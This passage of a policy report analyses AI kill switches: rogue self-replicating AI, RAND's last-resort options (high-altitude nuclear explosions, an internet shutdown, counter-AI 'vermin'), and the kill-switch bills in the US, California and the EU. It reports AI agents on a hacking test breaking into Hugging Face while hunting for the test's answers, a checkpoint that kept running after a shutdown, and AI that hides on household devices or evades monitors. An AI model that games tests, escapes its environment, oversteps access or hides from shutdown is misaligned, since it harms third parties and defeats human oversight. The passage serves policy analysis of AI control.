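This flexibility may also make an AI worm easier to notice than a simple program that does the same thing every time. Small models make mistakes, and a failed attempt can break a device or alert its owner.

### Whether ordinary security would contain them

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and worked on the experiment with Air, says the world is close to the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts this with the view of Jamieson O'Reilly, who specialises in testing companies' defences. O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

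File size supports O'Reilly's view. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. One of them, Jeff Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Mythos could not currently spread this way because it needs too much hardware. He is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

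These objections are strong for large models on well-run networks. But monitoring helps only where someone uses it. OpenAI, for example, did not apply its automatic reviewer to the tests that led to the July break-in. Hardly anyone monitors a TV box at home, and the Mozi botnet was still spreading among household devices long after it was supposedly shut down.

For now, a model small enough to hide on such devices is much less capable than one that needs a data centre, which limits the harm it could do. This protection weakens as small models improve. The risk exists even if models never try to escape by themselves, because a criminal could release an AI worm deliberately.

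### RAND's last-resort options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) assumes a far worse situation, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer considers only measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

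| Option | Main obstacles | Harm to people | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Many weapons needed; effect on electronics uncertain | Loss of power and communications; possible nuclear war | Shielded machines and backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Control spread across many companies and countries | Loss of services that depend on it, including some for public safety | Every copy already running |
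| AI programs that fight the rogue AI | Nobody has built them | They could get out of control themselves | Copies that outcompete them |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that the pulse from one explosion would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal siding also weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate. If the AI survived, people would have destroyed the power grids and computers they needed to fight it.

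Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but probably incomplete. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run the root servers at the top of the name lookup system. If those servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored copies, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Stopping the networks that route traffic would require control of many companies outside the United States. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

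None of this would delete any copies of the AI, so people would still have to find and remove them. They would have to organise that work without the internet, much as Rogers' staff had to manage without their phones in 2022.

Vermeer thinks AI programs are more promising, though still speculative. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needed. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. Defenders could run this second program on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever computing power it could find on scattered devices. But a program kept under tight human control might be too restricted to defeat the rogue AI, and a kill switch built into the vermin could give the rogue AI a way to disable them.

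Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning with other countries. This conclusion does not cover smaller emergencies. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and expects them to be better where people can identify specific targets.

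Finding those targets may be the hard part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, as it was for Hugging Face in July.

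## Proposed AI kill switches measured against the record

American politicians designed their 2026 kill switch proposals for an easier situation than Vermeer's, one in which a known company still runs the dangerous model and officials can order that company to stop it. Past cases suggest that such a law should also require a shutdown procedure, emergency access that works when the network is down, and a check that every version of the model is off. Knight Capital had no procedure for halting its router, Facebook's engineers lost their emergency access along with the network, and OpenAI overlooked one version of the model it was shutting down.

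### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is a US House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security new powers to use through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, or a product built on one. It must offer the system to others over a network, and it must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. The Secretary would update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering the cost to small businesses and how developers release their model weights.

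The revenue condition could leave out a dangerous newcomer, because a company could spend billions on a model and stay outside the law until the year after its sales reached $500 million. The largest resellers might count as covered companies because they operate products built on these models, but a small reseller probably would not.

A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests
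- cut off all of its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

The ability to suspend particular users would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because the company could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. The bill also does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping the model's answers. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the model weights, which keeps the evidence for investigators but also makes the shutdown reversible.

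Before issuing such an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order could require any of the four actions, as long as it was proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline in hours for any of this. It also does not let the company wait until after the cut-off to notify users, although an early warning gives anyone misusing the model time to continue.

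The bill's strongest provision requires the Secretary to verify a company's reported compliance by audit, inspection or another forensic review. No regulator did this for Knight Capital's router or Anthropic's models while the stop was under way. But the check covers only compliance with the order. If an order named one model, an auditor could confirm that it was off while a related checkpoint kept running, as one did at OpenAI in July.

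Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Reports on that schedule could support an investigation, but they would come too late for an emergency stop. The deadline also would not speed up detection. OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face eight days before OpenAI's first alert, and the 15 days would have started only when OpenAI knew what had happened. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so other companies might not learn from them.

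A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The higher fine is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of that of a company that earns $50 billion. The Secretary must hold a hearing before imposing either fine, so a company that resisted could keep its model running for some time. The government could also ask a federal court to intervene, even before an expected violation occurred.

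The bill exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, which could weaken the requirement to have a working switch. The exemption is fair to a company that finds a fault by testing its switch, but the bill does not require tests, so a company might discover a fault only when it tries to obey an order. Google's engineers once found during a drill that their rollback did not work, and they had another method ready.

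### Whether the recent incidents would count

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office cites two recent events as reasons for the bill: the break-in at Hugging Face and the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when officials had to "awkwardly use an export law". It is doubtful that the Secretary could have issued an emergency order in either case.

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

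- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion applies.

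The exclusion arguably does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test either. However, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. ExploitGym was a structured test, and the agents were still looking for its answers.

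Even without the exclusion, lawyers could disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on the test, so the break-in could be an unintended way to reach an intended goal. The definition mentions only goals, but the bill's examples of lost control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission or subverts monitoring, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover methods too.

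The wording probably reflects when the drafters wrote it. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure.

If the exclusion applied, OpenAI would have had no duty under the bill to report the break-in, and the Secretary could not have ordered it to stop the tests. OpenAI did both without an order, but another company might not. The same question about the exclusion would arise for the intrusions that Anthropic found in its old test records.

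Some exclusion is reasonable because developers provoke their models on purpose. If they had to report every simulated escape, officials would receive a flood of reports and developers might test less. But the bill could exclude only events that stay on machines whose owners agreed to the test. Developers would still not have to report simulated escapes, but they would have to report an intrusion into another company's systems, even if it began during a test.

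The Fable 5 case is even further from meeting the bill's conditions. Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, which is different from the model pursuing a goal of its own, and nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage. The Secretary also has to determine that an incident has already occurred, so a serious risk would not be enough. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, says in the announcement that it would let the government act against "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but in the bill that kind of risk appears only in a list of matters for the Secretary to consider when writing rules.

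Officials worried about another jailbreak might therefore use export controls again. The bill leaves that power in place.

### California's proposals

California's legislature passed a kill switch requirement, SB 1047, two years earlier. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), the bill would have required large AI developers to be able to fully shut down their models, and critics including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face complained that its requirements were technically infeasible. The bill's definition of a full shutdown also covered derived models that the developer controlled, which would have included the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in 2026.

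Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. A group of experts he convened after the veto published a report in June 2025 that did not mention a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September 2026, after AI agents carried out break-ins that summer.

California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several measures, including a kill switch for the most advanced models. An independent organisation would keep checking that the switch works. This goes further than the federal bill, under which an auditor checks a shutdown only after an emergency order. Repeated checks might have revealed the flaws that Rogers and Cloudflare discovered during their outages.

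Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor's summary, explains that companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It would also set basic safety standards and require independent testing from training onwards, and it could limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

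In *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Johnson (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself. Refusal has rarely caused delay. Knight, Cloudflare and OpenAI all wanted to end their faults, but lost time because they had not noticed them or did not know the cause. The closest case to a refusal came on 12 June, when Anthropic's chief executive did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 before the order arrived. A state power would still be useful against a less cooperative company, and the possibility of an order might make other companies decide faster.

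Independent checks would also take time to set up. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for certifying the organisations that might do this work. These organisations would need staff who understand both a developer's models and the systems that run them, and developers are competing for the same people.

### Finding the right switch

One AI system has many possible off switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts them by "intervention level", from the chips and buildings used to run a model up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organisations technically able to stop the system there. An owner may be a cloud company or a network operator instead of the developer.

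Owners can also choose how much to stop at each level. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader stops may cause more disruption, and advise policymakers to consider how technically and politically feasible each kind of stop is.

The right level depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a hosted model, the developer can refuse the criminal's requests, or someone can block the address they come from. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, officials may need the owners of different systems to carry out several broader stops. Before ordering a stop, officials have to find out where the incident comes from, which stop would do the least damage, who can carry it out and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the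 stop worked.

These questions would have been useful in July. Hugging Face could stop the agents at its own network but did not know where they were running. For a week, nobody could have ordered the company running them to shut them down. A power to order shutdowns does not help unless someone also collects the evidence and passes it to the right company.

The federal bill mainly covers companies that run and sell large AI systems. The Secretary can send them orders, but a firm that only rents out chips or carries internet traffic would usually fall outside the definition. That limit is reasonable while the developer cooperates and controls its machines. If a developer loses control of them, officials would need to reach the data centre or the network, and the bill would give them little help.

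Even a list of telephone numbers for each level would be worth keeping, but officials and companies would have to test the lines with many people calling at once. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers had a number for Waymo during the December 2025 blackout, and one of them still spent 53 minutes on a call.

### The proposals and the five stages

The European Union's AI Act differs from both American proposals. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets human overseers halt the system in a safe state. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, so this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

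In the table, the California column is based on the governor's summary, the executive order and Johnson's account. The EU column covers only the stop requirement and the related duties of human overseers.

| Stage and test | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: who has to notice the fault? | No monitoring duty; companies report within 15 days of awareness | Independent testing and wider incident reporting | Human overseers must be able to spot faults |
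| Decision: who can order a stop? | Homeland Security, after an incident | The company, then the state if it refuses | The person overseeing the system |
| Delivery: is there a time limit? | "As soon as practicable" | "Immediate", without a figure | None |
| Delivery: must the switch have independent access? | No | Not specified | No |
| Delivery and clean-up: does the stop reach resellers and customers? | Large resellers perhaps; notice to users where practicable | Not specified | Depends on who operates the system |
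| Clean-up: must someone find leftover copies? | No explicit duty | Not specified | No |
| Confirmation: does anyone check the stop? | Government audit after an order | Independent checks that the switch works | No separate check |
| All stages: are drills compulsory? | No | Ongoing verification could include them | No |
| Safe state: does the rule define one? | No; rule-writers consider harm to infrastructure | Not specified | Requires one but does not define it |

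None of the proposals sets a stopping time in hours or minutes. A single time limit for the whole process would be hard to choose. Anthropic's API began refusing requests four and a half hours after the June order, while OpenAI needed more than a week to find the last known version of its research model. A limit long enough to find every copy would be far too long for closing a gateway. A short limit would give companies a reason to define the stop narrowly and leave out the search for copies. Separate limits for cutting off users, reaching resellers and finding related versions would avoid both problems.

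The Secretary could fill some of these gaps when writing rules under the federal bill, but the timetable makes that difficult. The first compulsory rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, but the agency has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies would therefore have to build the switch before seeing the government's technical advice on it.

The bill also leaves graduated responses partly to the Secretary. Lieu's office says the bill would establish a framework of steps, from slowing a system down to shutting it down fully, but the bill only directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take such steps. These include disabling one of a model's abilities and moving a service that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. For customers who rely on an AI model, a tested backup could matter more than any other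 part of the bill.

The bill's four capabilities also don't cover work an AI agent has already started, such as programs it has launched on other machines. A rule could require the company to keep a record of these programs and end them where it lawfully can. None of the proposals would stop open-weight copies that other people have downloaded.

### Before or after a court

H.R. 9917 requires a company to obey an emergency order first and challenge it afterwards. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request does not suspend the order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. A company that uses the full 48 hours may therefore wait a week for a decision from the official who issued the order. It can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not prevent that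 court from suspending the order while it considers the case.

Anthropic favoured the opposite sequence in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October 2026. The government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company would keep the model online while the judge considered the evidence. Anthropic's preference is understandable, since it had lost two products to an order it thought baseless, but other developers would have the same interest.

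The rule for pausing Fable 5 also applies here, with C as the daily cost of the pause, D as the extra daily harm if the government's fears are correct, and p as the chance that they are. If a court takes w days to decide, stopping first costs w × C and prevents expected harm of w × p × D, so it is the better choice under the same condition as before:

p × D > C

If the harm stays the same from day to day, a longer court case increases the potential harm under both sequences but does not by itself favour either.

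Waiting is much worse when the harm is growing. If copies of an AI worm doubled every three days, there would be about five times as many after a week in court. New evidence can also change the estimate of D. In the June case, Anthropic was later able to show that other models reproduced the demonstration in Amazon's report. A judge who heard that on the first day might have lowered the estimate enough to reject the order.

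A law could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary's order take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a court extended it. To get an extension, the government would have to show its evidence while the company complied. H.R. 9917 has no expiry date for orders, so a company that lost its first appeal could remain shut down until the government lifted the order or a court intervened. An expiry date would help little with a short outage, because most of the harm to customers would occur before any court could act.

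### Objections to government shutdown powers

The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against a company it dislikes. Critics already suspected this in June, because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon. H.R. 9917 defines lost control broadly enough to worry them, since the definition covers any pursuit of an unintended goal outside testing and is not limited to the examples given. An official looking for a pretext could apply it to a chatbot that flattered its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

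Lieu answers that the government needs a clear authority and process, which it lacked in June. The bill offers more protection than a telephone call with a 90-minute deadline, because the Secretary has to consult two other officials, choose a proportionate action and report the reasons to Congress. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, and all three officials serve the same president. Requiring the government to publish a summary of the evidence would make abuse riskier for it, although the summary might have to leave out details that attackers could use.

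Another objection is that attackers could use an emergency switch to take a widely used AI service offline. H.R. 9917 reduces this danger by leaving the switch with the company, so an intruder at Homeland Security could not trigger it directly. A forged order might still work if the company's staff had never practised checking one. They would need a quick way to confirm an order's origin without relying on ordinary email.

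A shutdown can also damage services that depend on the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, programs that requested it by name stopped working. The federal bill requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. A shutdown order has to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not separately require the Secretary to weigh the harm the shutdown would cause. A model helping to run a hospital might need to hand over its work before it stopped, and officials might not know which hospitals used it. AI companies could prepare by telling their customers to choose a fallback.

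Some opponents think legislators are acting too soon. *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked a separate bill on 16 September. According to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before the technology was understood.

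Supporters of H.R. 9917 reply that control helps a technology to spread. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. That may be true of a bank choosing an AI agent, but companies would not need a law to make them build good switches if customer demand were already enough. Knight Capital had no way to halt its router, despite strong commercial reasons to want one.

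Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down. The result is good evidence that the general idea is popular, but it is little help in judging whether voters would want a particular official to hold the power or would accept losing a service they use every day.

### Where the bills stand

None of the American kill switch proposals had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives record for H.R. 9917 lists its introduction on 23 July and no later version. The bill has two sponsors from different parties, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described it as bipartisan on the day it was introduced.

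Paul blocked Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would make companies build an emergency off switch for superintelligent models. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no member objects, so one senator could stop it, but the objection did not defeat the bill permanently. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to kill switch legislation from Representative Thomas Kean of New Jersey.

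These federal bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which would give Lieu and Moran a chance to change the testing exclusion.

California may move sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the legislature passes a law, the state's recommendations give it no power to order a shutdown. According to the executive order, California has 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so a state law would reach many developers directly. It might be harder to enforce against copies that resellers run in other states.
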